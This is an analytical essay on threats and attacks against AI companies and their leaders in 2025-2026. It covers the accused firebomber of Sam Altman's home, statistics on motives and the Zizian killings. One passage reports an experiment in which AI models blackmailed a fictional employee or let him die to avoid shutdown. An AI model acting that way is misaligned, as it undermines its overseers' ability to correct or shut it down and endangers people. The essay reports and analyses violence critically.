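Threats are more common than attacks and harder to interpret. Anthropic reported threats against its executives and employees to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which draws on police records that the San Francisco Standard reviewed. In five of those cases, the person made the threat to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, or to customer support.

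Three of these cases had little in common, and none of the three people is known to have mentioned extinction. In June a man in Oklahoma who couldn't get a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee thought the threat credible because the man had a history of violence, though the company has no office in Oklahoma. In July a user threatened, in a message to Claude, to bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. When the Standard made contact months later, the user complained about the damage AI does to "people with neurodivergent profiles". In August a man wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later said he hadn't been serious and was embarrassed.

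South Korean police also visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

These numbers depend heavily on what companies choose to report. The American Prospect says that Anthropic has begun making routine reports to police departments across the country. It quotes Anthropic's statement to The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that the company tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". According to the Journal, Anthropic's security team was already tracking several of the people it reported. A company that watches more closely will find more threats even if its users are no angrier. The San Francisco records also cover only Anthropic's reports, so they give no count for OpenAI.

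Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, found that local officials across the United States were receiving threats as opposition to data centres grew. Police were also arresting residents at public meetings, though these arrests did not necessarily involve violence.

The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, observed a rise in direct online threats against people it described as driving AI forward, and against policymakers and companies behind new data centres. The most frequent threat was to sabotage data centres. According to the Counter Extremism Project's summary of this work, there were hundreds of threatening posts, but they made up only a small fraction of the wider discussion.

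### The incidents in order

The legal status of the European cases is as of May 2026, when Lubrano wrote.

| Date | Target | Harm | Stated or alleged motive | Legal status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | AI campus under construction, Meudon, France | Arson | Surveillance and war | Anarchist cell claimed it | Lubrano |
| Jan 2026 | Power cables, Berlin | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power | Fossil fuels and data centres' energy use | Vulkangruppe claimed it | Lubrano |
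| 3 Apr 2026 | Alleged plot, Rome; specific target unclear | None | Hostility to industrial society | One man arrested | Lubrano |
| 6 Apr 2026 | Councillor's home, Indianapolis | 13 bullets hit the house | Planned data centre | Unresolved | Counter Extremism Project |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Technology centre under construction, Pisa | Incendiary devices | Links between research and war | Anarchist cell claimed it | Lubrano |
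| 7 Apr 2026 | Electrical facilities near Bourges, France | Incendiary devices | Links between technology and war | Anarchist cell claimed it | Lubrano |
| 10 Apr 2026 | Altman's home, San Francisco | Firebomb | Human extinction from AI | One man charged; awaiting a preliminary hearing as of July 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 12 Apr 2026 | Altman's home | Gunfire | Unknown | Two people caught | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
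| June 2026 | Anthropic's staff | Threat with a pistol | Refund dispute | Reported to police | Focal News |
| 21 June 2026 | Substation, Mesa, Arizona | Nearly $148,000 in damage; accused man severely burned | Unknown | Indicted; trial tentatively set for 10 March 2027 | Focal News |
| 29 July 2026 | Anthropic's headquarters | Bomb threat | Possibly AI's effect on neurodivergent people | Reported to police; unclear whether anyone was arrested | Focal News |
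| Aug 2026 | Dario Amodei | Threat mentioning a rifle | None; the man said he wasn't serious | Reported to police | Focal News |
| By Dec 2026 | Anthropic's headquarters | Threat | Unknown | Police visited a man in South Korea | Radar Digital |

ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on 8 July that a judge had set a date for the preliminary hearing in the firebombing case. The only person injured in any of these accounts is the man accused of the Mesa bombing. That is partly luck, since bullets and firebombs at people's homes could easily have killed someone.

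### Sorting them by motive

Sorting the nine attacks and plots, and the four individual threats, by their main known motive gives the following:

| Main motive | Attacks and plots | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1 | 0 |
| Data centres | 2 | 0 |
| Surveillance and war | 3 | 0 |
| Hostility to industrial society | 1 | 0 |
| Jobs | 0 | 0 |
| Personal grievance | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown or none | 2 | 2 |

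Surprisingly, none of the nine attacks is known to have been motivated by fear of job losses. Nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, according to a Stanford report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The Soufan Center (2025) also found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in online opposition to the centres. A fear can therefore be widespread, and prompt a good deal of violent talk, without leading to an attack that anyone can trace to it.

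Some of the sorting is debatable. The Berlin attack appears under data centres because the Vulkangruppe named them, but it also named the fossil fuel industry, and Lubrano treats the defence of nature as one of the pillars of the group's ideology. The attack would fit almost as well under hostility to industrial society.

### What share involves extinction?

One attack in nine is 11%. Reasonable people could get quite different figures from the same events, depending on which ones they count and how they define the motive:

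| Counting rule | Extinction cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All nine attacks and plots | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Attacks and plots, plus the four threats | 1 of 13 | 8% |
| Only attacks whose known motive mentions AI or data centres | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Only attacks on people's homes | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| All nine, if both unknown motives turn out to be extinction | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| All nine, plus five wider attacks on technology | 1 of 14 | 7% |

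A stricter researcher would leave out the five wider attacks in the last row, and a more generous one might include them. Lubrano reports four of them. In spring 2025, anarchists attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities. During that year's Cannes film festival, arsonists cut power to about 160,000 homes and said they were also aiming at technology factories. Later in 2025, anarchists burned power pylons supplying the Adlershof technology park near Berlin, and saboteurs hit railway lines in Italy during the 2026 Winter Olympics. In the fifth attack, protesters set a fire at a data centre in Kathmandu, which The Soufan Center describes as "not an AI data center".

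Defining extinction loosely also changes the answer. Lubrano thinks anti-technology extremists in general see technology as an existential threat to the planet and humanity, and act with a sense of apocalyptic urgency. A researcher who counted those beliefs as fear of extinction could add the Berlin attack and the Rome plot, for three cases out of nine. That would be a mistake in this dispute, because the belief that industry is destroying nature and enslaving people is much older than the AI safety movement and differs from expecting a superhuman machine to kill everyone.

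Jordyn Abrams also distinguishes two kinds of extremists in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026). Some have a wholly technological goal, such as destroying AI or the industrial system. Others already belong to a violent movement and use grievances about technology to serve its wider aims. The anarchists behind the attacks in Meudon, Pisa and Bourges seem closer to the second kind, since their main complaint was about war and the state. Leaving their attacks out would raise the share that came from fear of extinction to one in six.

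None of these counts include the threats a Stop AI co-founder allegedly made against OpenAI in November 2025, because no attack on the company followed. If they were added to the threats, two of 14 cases would come from fear of extinction. The counts also exclude the killings linked to the Zizians, a small group with roots in AI safety circles, because the victims had no part in building AI.

Under every rule in the table, fear of extinction does not account for most of the violence against AI and the technology around it. But critics of doom messaging mainly worry about attacks on the people who build AI, and the evidence on those attacks is less favorable to its defenders. Both physical attacks on an AI executive's home were at Altman's, and the only one with a known motive allegedly came from fear of extinction. That makes the share 100%, but a percentage means little when it is based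 on one case.

These shares also don't measure what the warnings caused. If doom messaging did cause the firebombing, the fact that anarchists were burning power cables in Berlin would not reduce the messaging's role in it.

### The missing database

Lubrano says there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism. Researchers who record terrorist attacks have often missed the technological motive or put such cases under broader headings, such as anarchist, right-wing or radical environmentalist. He wants them to recode the attacks in existing databases. He cites Europol statistics in which left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of all terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, counting failed and foiled ones. Those percentages don't show how many of the attacks were aimed at technology, let alone at AI.

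He reads the recent incidents as fragmented and geographically scattered, with most carried out by lone actors and decentralised cells. He sees some coordination but no international campaign, though the attackers tend to pick similar targets. They mostly damage property and infrastructure, and seldom cause casualties.

Lubrano also thinks the violence is escalating, and he worries more about attacks on individuals than about sabotage. He may be right, but an escalation is hard to establish without the database he says is missing. The history he recounts gives some reason for doubt, since people were attacking the makers of technology years before most of the public knew about chatbots, and the violence has fallen as well as risen. Eco-extremists killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011, and anarchists wounded the head of an Italian nuclear engineering company in 2012. The Mexican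 network went on to claim 48 attacks, but its activity then seems to have died down.

Some violence also occurred before most of the nine incidents. In September 2025, *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, by the risk intelligence company RANE, described sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure. RANE expected much more to come.

### What one attack can show

If attacks motivated by fear of extinction happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate, the number in any one year follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. If a year had exactly one attack, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks a year.

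At the lower extreme, the rate is so small that there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing any attack at all:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 0.03.

At the upper extreme, the rate is so large that there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one attack or none:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 5.6.

A single attack in a year is compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from about one attack every forty years to more than five a year. A year with no attacks is compatible with any rate up to about 3.7 a year. These ranges mostly overlap, so the change from no extinction-motivated attacks in 2025 to one in 2026 does not prove a trend.

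If the danger was the same in both years and only one attack happened, there was a one in two chance that it would fall in the second year and look like a rise. With four attacks in total, a rise from zero to four would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. A rise from zero would have to reach five attacks before that probability fell below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

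Lubrano set out to describe the previous few months, so his timeline leaves out most of 2025. That may be why the wider list seems to show a clearer rise, with eight of its nine attacks and plots in 2026. If the two years were equally dangerous, a split that lopsided would have only about a 2% chance. Adding the five wider attacks, however, gives five in 2025 and nine in 2026, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of 2026 about 21% of the time. If the Tesla attacks are counted separately for each of the five cities Lubrano names, there are nine in each year and the rise disappears.

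Even these calculations overstate how reliably a busy month indicates the long-term rate, because they assume that the attacks were independent, and attacks can come in clusters. Anarchists struck in Pisa and near Bourges on the same day, and Lubrano thinks that publicity for one attack can inspire another.

### What else was rising

Even if a better database showed a real increase in violence, doom messaging would be only one of several possible explanations, because much else was changing at the same time.

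AI became much more visible in the physical world. Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to US Department of Energy figures that the Counter Extremism Project cites. More data centres mean more neighbours with complaints about noise, water and electricity bills, and more places to attack. The organisation also points out that the council member who approved a data centre lives nearby, even if the AI company is far away. Most opposition remains peaceful. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions, for example, a town near St. Louis where voters removed every incumbent on the council ballot after the council approved a data centre.

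Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, has attracted a large following. The man accused of firebombing Altman's home had previously written of "Luigi'ing" technology executives, according to Lubrano, who thinks the Mangione case influenced him. If so, the attack may have been motivated by fear of extinction, but the idea of targeting an executive may have come from a killing unrelated to AI. The Soufan Center noted in May 2026 that hostility to corporations in general had grown alongside hostility to AI.

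Media attention affects how many incidents are counted as violence against AI. After the firebombing, reporters had a reason to look for a link to AI in any shooting near a technology executive or any damage to a data centre's power supply. A few years earlier, a bomb at an Arizona substation might have remained a local crime story. Publicity could also encourage imitators, in which case some attacks would be prompted by coverage of earlier violence rather than by warnings about AI.

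The timing of the warnings doesn't show whether they lead to violence. Extinction warnings had circulated for years before the attacks, but their biggest surge came afterwards. Until September 2026, much of the public backlash was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Then, after an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, alarm about extinction spread to both parties in Washington. None of the attacks listed above came after that, but three months is far too short to show that the warnings are harmless. If attacks happened at a steady rate of one a year, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in three months. If the surge had doubled that rate, the chance would still be 61%.

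## What is known about the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home?

Much of the dispute over doom messaging is about Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston area, because the attack he is accused of is the only one with a known link to fear of extinction. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and prosecutors' allegations remain unproven. His beliefs are much better documented than most suspects' because he gave a recorded interview about ten weeks before the attack and a Substack account in his name has two long essays.

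### The morning of 10 April 2026

The most detailed official account is an affidavit by FBI special agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) in *Criminal Complaint*. It gives only the government's side and covers only the facts needed to justify an arrest.

Villalobos alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, but nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. According to security staff, he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

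The document had three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", included Moreno-Gama's name, stated that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, and listed names and addresses that apparently belonged to AI executives, board members and investors. It also contained the line about leading by example if he was going to advocate killing. The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discussed the danger of AI. The third part, a letter to Altman "if you make it", called his survival "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". Villalobos says Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas that day.

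The public has seen very little of this text. The complaint quotes a few sentences, but only the title of the part about extinction. Nobody outside the case can tell whether he cited any particular writer in that part, or how he reasoned from the danger of extinction to the attack.

### The charges and where they stand

State prosecutors brought eleven charges, eight over the house and three over the office, according to the SF District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026). The most serious are the two counts of attempted murder, which concern Altman and a security guard, and the state charges carry 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026).

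He also faces two federal charges, for attempting to destroy property with explosives and for possessing an unregistered firearm. The "firearm" is the incendiary device, which federal law puts in the same category as a gun. State prosecutors say he travelled from Texas with a real gun, ammunition, a knife and a list of targets, but Villalobos does not list a gun among the items police found on him. The property charge carries five to 20 years in prison and the firearm charge up to ten, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The US Attorney said prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

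Moreno-Gama's state public defender, Diamond Ward, called the attack "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. A week later, the defence asked a judge to release him or set bail at $10,000. The prosecutor replied that Moreno-Gama had spent weeks renting a car and getting a gun, ammunition and kerosene, and had wanted to kill the people in the house or "flush them out" and kill them as they left. Judge Kenneth Wine kept him in jail, calling it extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently", as Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain* reported.

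As of December 2026, neither the state case nor the federal case is known to have gone to trial or otherwise ended. On 8 July, a judge in the state case set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, which decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. Moreno-Gama had asked for the extra time. In the federal case, a magistrate ordered him held and set a preliminary hearing for 12 May, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home appears*. News outlets do not seem to have reported the outcome of either preliminary hearing.

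### What he read, wrote and said

Much of what is known about how Moreno-Gama came to his beliefs is his own account in *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), an interview for the podcast The Last Invention that was recorded in January and released after his arrest. He got an iPad at about ten and spent much of his childhood arguing in YouTube comment sections. ChatGPT came out when he was in his second year of high school, and at first he loved it because it made homework easy. He became curious about how it worked, which led him to videos about AI risk, probably starting with one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

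He said he hoped Yudkowsky was wrong and looked for a good rebuttal, but found that the other side mostly avoided the core arguments. He also named Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns against building superintelligence. He began lecturing his family about AI risk and became, in his own word, "annoying". His mother suggested he join an organisation, and he said he joined PauseAI in 2024.

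"Joined" may mean only that he signed up to PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI counted about 34 messages from him there over roughly two years, fewer than two a month, and flagged one as ambiguous. Calling him an active member would be an exaggeration, though he may have read far more than he wrote.

He probably wrote the longer argument, *AI Existential Risk*, around the turn of 2026, since it treats 2025 as past and is marked as edited in February. The essay, posted by the Substack account morenogama, calls extinction "nearly certain". It argues that AI is improving exponentially and will soon automate its own research, and that nobody knows how to make it safe. Its main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional employee, or let him die, to avoid being shut down.

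The essay then calls AI executives "most likely sociopathic/psychopathic" and repeats unproven accusations that Altman committed serious crimes. Yet its demands are conventional political ones: a stop to new data centres, a deal with China, international treaties, and as many people as possible campaigning and protesting. Violence is not among them, although the essay ends by saying that nothing is more pathetic than letting evil happen and doing nothing to stop it.

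*A Eulogy for Man*, an undated essay on the same account, morenogama, is more troubling. It praises people for caring about strangers and for being willing to die for ideas. It describes two ideal figures, the Martyr, who dies for his ideas if he must, and the Warrior, who is also willing to kill for them. It warns that the Warrior can never be certain he did good, and may discover that he "killed a person for no reason" because nothing changed afterwards, but it still asks the reader to follow the spirit of both figures. With hindsight, this looks like a man talking himself into violence. But people have written admiringly of warriors for thousands of years, and the essay names no target.

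In January the podcast's staff noticed him on the Stop AI Discord server, where he used the name Butlerian Jihad, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He was asking whether talking about violence would get him banned, according to the host's written account for Longview Investigations. When a reporter asked him privately what he meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione and the UnitedHealthcare killing. Fox News later repeated the phrase from The Wall Street Journal, which had seen screenshots of the messages. The reports confirm a single exchange with the podcast's staff, not several separate threats.

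In the interview, he said the remark was meant to be provocative and that people shouldn't take it literally. He wanted regulation and a cap on data centres, and thought activists must "exhaust all our peaceful means first" before even considering violence. The host asked whether people should stop extinction by any means necessary if the industry kept going as it was. After a long pause, he said, "no comment". Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make much difference and it wasn't practical.

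His objection in January was mostly practical, and XLR8Harder warned that this kind of restraint could give way. He may have got around his objection by deciding to recruit others, since one man could achieve little alone. Federal prosecutors say the document included an appeal for others to join his movement and a list of further targets. This is a guess about his reasoning, but it fits both the interview and the few lines of the document that are public.

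### What a stated motive proves

If Moreno-Gama carried out the attack, the document is good evidence of why he thought he was doing it. It matches what he said in January, when he had no attack to justify, so he is unlikely to have invented the fear of extinction as an excuse or to have gone to Altman's house over a private quarrel.

But a reason is different from a cause. A person's reason is the consideration he has in mind when he acts, while a cause, as meant here, is something without which he would not have acted. Suppose a man quits his job after a row with his boss and tells everyone that the row was why. He may be sincere, yet have been so sick of the work that he would have quit that month anyway. His sincerity can't settle whether the row caused him to quit, because he can't observe what he would have done without it any more than anyone else can.

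The same problem arises in using the document to choose between explanations. If warnings about AI turned a peaceful young man violent, he would very likely write about extinction, say with a probability of 90%. He would be about as likely to write the same pages if psychosis made him violent and his beliefs about AI only determined whom he attacked. If the probability is 90% in both cases, the document doesn't favour either explanation. But it is strong evidence against any explanation in which AI played no part, since hardly anyone with a different grievance would write a three-part document about AI.

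Another reason to be careful with the document is that its writer said he meant it to show his sincerity, and he was addressing people he hoped would follow him. Someone writing for that purpose would probably leave out his doubts, his illness or a wish to be famous.

### Did the warnings make him violent?

There is strong evidence that doom messaging shaped his beliefs. He named the speakers who persuaded him, described how they did it, and recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book in his essay. He did this before the attack, apparently without pressure to blame them. A critic who says he learned his fear of extinction from the AI safety movement is almost certainly right.

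It is harder to say which messages mattered most, because he drew on so many. His essay cites warnings from Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Altman himself, along with Anthropic's own research and measurements of AI progress by research groups. One of his favourite arguments used a 25% risk estimate that the essay attributes to Amodei. In the interview he asked who would cross a bridge if its engineer gave it a 25% chance of collapsing, and he spoke of a one in four chance that everybody dies. In the essay, however, the estimate is for things going "really really badly", which is vaguer. If campaigners had kept quiet, he could still have found much of his case in what the companies said, though perhaps nobody would have got him interested in the first place.

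His anger at Altman had other sources too. The argument that a superhuman AI would kill everyone doesn't require its builders to be psychopaths. The essay also makes accusations about Altman's private life, and about billionaires' bunkers and supposed obsession with immortality. People can pick up that kind of hostility almost anywhere online without encountering the AI safety movement.

There is little evidence about the step from belief to violence. He had held the belief since at least 2024, and in January 2026 he was still recommending policy and protest, along with an ominous "no comment". Prosecutors say that by April he had planned a murder. His belief had stayed much the same for two years, so it can't by itself explain why he acted that spring.

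In a February edit to his essay, he wrote that the work AI models can do was already growing much faster than he had thought. If he concluded that time had run out, he might have started to see the same belief as a reason to act at once. Critics of doom messaging worry about this kind of short deadline, although the edit cites measurements of AI progress and not a campaigner's forecast.

### The example of Luigi Mangione

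Killing an executive is an unusual way to resist a technology, and Moreno-Gama clearly had a recent example in mind. When the podcast's host raised the Mangione case, Moreno-Gama said he didn't agree with what Mangione had done but found it interesting that "a lot of people were able to excuse it". He thought a single attack would achieve nothing, but public sympathy for an attacker may have made him think it could achieve more.

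It is unclear how much weight to give the phrase "Luigi-ing". As he said, people use such phrases all the time, and nearly all of them never attack anybody. The quoted lines of the document don't mention Mangione. On the evidence so far, Mangione's example probably helped to shape the plan. It might also have turned a fantasy into a plan, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Mental illness

The defence has said from the start that Moreno-Gama was in a mental health crisis. Ward said the young man went to community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record, and that his mental health then declined. He sought treatment, including for psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, and began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026. She said he had more than one diagnosis. His parents called him a loving person who had recently been suffering from a mental illness.

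At the July hearing, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion, a California procedure in which a judge can suspend a prosecution while the accused gets treatment. Ward told reporters that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. She also said that he was receiving treatment and that the defence was not seeking diversion for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco. A qualifying diagnosis makes someone eligible to be considered for diversion, but it is not a ruling that illness caused the attack.

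The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in the spring that there was no evidence of mental health problems, and that she saw someone who "understood what he believed his mission to be". Her claim about his mental health now looks too strong, given the diagnosis. But the dispute is hard for outsiders to judge, because the defence gave prosecutors a doctor's report with most of the text blacked out and said it owed them nothing more until 30 days before trial. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute, since evidence of psychosis might help the defence argue that he did not intend to kill, while evidence of careful planning helps the prosecution show that he did.

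Several weeks of planning doesn't rule out psychosis, because a person can pursue a delusional aim in an organised way. The podcast host's impression of an "earnest, cogent 19-year-old" is also weak evidence against it, because the interview took place in late January, before the accused man began to see a psychiatrist, and his condition could have got much worse by April. Judge Wine accepted that he might be "seriously mentally ill" but kept him in jail because the bail hearing was about whether he was dangerous.

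The belief that AI could cause human extinction is too common to be a symptom of psychosis, and some people who study AI share it. Ward has also said that Moreno-Gama is autistic, but autism is a developmental condition, not a form of psychosis, and nothing public suggests that it led to the attack. Most people who hold the belief never attack anyone, and neither do most people with psychosis, so neither the belief nor a diagnosis fully explains this attack.

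Illness fits the timing better than the other explanations, because the warnings had been reaching him for years, while the known decline came in the last few months. But the date he started treatment doesn't show when he became ill. The belief may also have contributed to the illness, since a teenager convinced that everyone he knows will soon be killed is likely to be distressed. If doom messaging helped to make him ill and the illness made him violent, the messaging would still have contributed to the attack.

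The prosecution's account of him implicates doom messaging more than the defence's does. If he was healthy and clear-headed, as the prosecution says, and followed an argument to murder, he would be close to the rare idealist whom McCauley and Moskalenko found so hard to explain. The defence says he was in acute psychosis, in which case he might have fixed on some other danger if he had never heard of AI.

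### Isolation, and several causes together

Isolation is the weakest of the main explanations. Moreno-Gama had spent much of his youth online, and his family had tired of hearing about AI. But he had a job, parents who supported him and a church in Texas whose members offered help, and his mother moved to be near him after the arrest. He was taking college classes in January, but in April Villalobos referred to the college as his former one. If he dropped out in between, he may have lost some of the structure in his life just as his health got worse, but no report gives a date or reason.

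He may not have acted alone. He checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, and two days later a young woman phoned to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June the police were trying to identify her as a possible accomplice. She may have been a friend who knew nothing about the attack. If she did help him, he would not fit the usual picture of a lonely young man radicalised online, and investigators would want to know what she believed.

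In the most plausible account, the belief gave him a reason and a target, the Mangione case suggested a method, and illness may have weakened whatever had held him back in January. Nothing in the record contradicts this account, but that is weak support because an explanation with so many parts can be adjusted to fit almost any facts.

If several causes worked together, it makes little sense to divide the blame among them. Suppose, with made-up figures, that he would have had a 1% chance of attacking with the belief alone, 1% with illness alone, and 50% with both. Removing either one would have cut the risk by 98%, from 50% to 1%. Each could then be called responsible for 98% of the risk, and the shares would add up to 196%. People who say he was ill and people who say he was radicalised may both be right.

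Ward told reporters that the accused man had been publicly advocating "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to the Associated Press (2026). His essay and most of his interview support her account. They show that he knew the lawful options and recommended them to others, which makes it harder to argue that he had never heard the case for peaceful campaigning. They can't show whether that case delayed any turn to violence, or whether he would have stayed peaceful if he had never come across the warnings about AI.

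A trial would probably make more of the document public, and might reveal his medical records and what he was reading in February and March. But it would not have to settle what caused the attack. To convict him of attempted murder, a jury must find that he intended to kill, and he could have intended that whether the idea came from a YouTube video, a murder in Manhattan or a psychotic episode.

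## What happened when people inside AI safety circles were linked to violence?

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home, was at most on the fringe of the campaign groups. The Zizians and Sam Kirchner were much closer to the AI safety movement. The Zizians are a small group that grew out of the Bay Area's rationalist community, where much of the movement also began, and authorities have linked them to six deaths. Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, and in November 2025 his colleagues said he might use a weapon on people at AI companies. The Zizian killings have little visible connection to fear of AI. Kirchner's case is strongly connected to that fear, but the only reported attack was on a fellow activist.

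### How the Zizians broke away

Rationalists try to reason more accurately and to act on their conclusions, and many of them have worried about AI for years. Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska and a keen reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky, moved to the Bay Area to join them. In 2017 she began recruiting people to live on boats, partly because housing cost so much. Some of the group later moved into trailers and box trucks on a lot in Vallejo, California, owned by Curtis Lind, who had kept a boat in the same harbour as theirs. Outsiders call them Zizians, after LaSota, but they don't use the name or consider themselves a group with a clear leader.

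AI was one of many things the group cared about. Members described themselves as "vegan anarchotranshumanists", believed eating meat was gravely wrong, and wanted to protect all sentient life, including animals, from dangers such as AI. LaSota also taught that the two halves of a person's brain could have different genders and conflicting values. Members claimed to let one half of the brain sleep at a time, a form of sleep deprivation they thought would strengthen their commitment.

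Their ideas about decision-making came from timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. Under standard causal decision theory, people compare the consequences of the acts open to them now. Under Yudkowsky's alternative, they also consider that others may predict how they will choose. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and will otherwise do $1,000 of damage. Once the threat arrives, paying is cheaper, but someone who predictably never pays may get fewer threats. With these figures, a policy of refusing costs less overall if it deters more than nine threats in ten.

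The Zizians took the theory to require resolute opposition to whatever they saw as wrong, which goes much further than the theory does. A landlord who wants his rent, or an officer who stops a car, usually hasn't predicted how far the other person will go. In that case, refusing to back down deters nothing and turns a small loss into a large one. If any rationalist idea helped turn the group's disputes violent, it is more likely to have been this reading of decision theory than fear of extinction.

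LaSota's break with the community was gradual. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran rationality workshops, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and behaviour. A committee overruled Salamon, but CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns. LaSota and her associates accused CFAR and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donations and ignoring animals in their plans for AI.

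In 2019 she and three others protested at a CFAR retreat, two of them in robes and masks. An emergency call led police to believe wrongly that the protesters were armed, and officers arrested all four. The protesters accused CFAR employees of making a false report. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning that called the group a cult and gave it its name. By this time the group's main quarrel was with organisations trying to make AI safe, not with the companies building it.

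### The six deaths

Prosecutors accuse members of the group of killing four people. Courthouse News has written of six murders, but that figure includes two members whom other people shot.

Emma Borhanian, a member, died first, on 15 November 2022. Members had allegedly stopped paying Lind rent during the pandemic, and he had sued them. Lind, then 80, said several people attacked him when he came to fix a water leak. They stabbed him about 50 times, blinded him in one eye and left a sword through his body. When he regained consciousness, he shot two of them, killing Borhanian. Prosecutors charged Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian, on the theory that their attack had forced Lind to shoot. Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. A judge suspended Dao's case over doubts about Dao's fitness to stand trial, according to Courthouse News' *Judge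 halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025). The trial is now due to start in January 2027.

On 31 December 2022, Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle had become estranged from them that year and grown close to LaSota. In June 2026 prosecutors charged her with first-degree murder and conspiracy. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports that her mother had texted her that day, her birthday, to say she regretted the rift. The evidence includes enhanced audio of someone saying "Mom" outside the house, and shell casings from the daughter's yard in Vermont that match those at the scene. The district attorney said, "We don't have a smoking gun", but that there was no doubt she was partly responsible. She denies it and has suggested her father may have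 killed her mother and then himself, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026).

Lind survived the attack in 2022, but on 17 January 2025 someone stabbed him to death outside his property. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist. Prosecutors believe Snyder wanted to stop Lind from testifying against his former tenants, Bauman reported for Open Vallejo, a local news outlet. From jail, Snyder dictated a letter to Yudkowsky saying he was a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it. Snyder was still awaiting trial in February 2026.

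Three days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in northern Vermont for an immigration check. A government database wrongly listed the visa of a German passenger, Ophelia Bauckholt, as expired. Prosecutors allege that the driver, Teresa Youngblut, opened fire. Maland died, and another agent wounded Youngblut and killed Bauckholt. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reported that the case had its first hearing in more than a year in September 2026, with the two sides still disputing the exchange of evidence.

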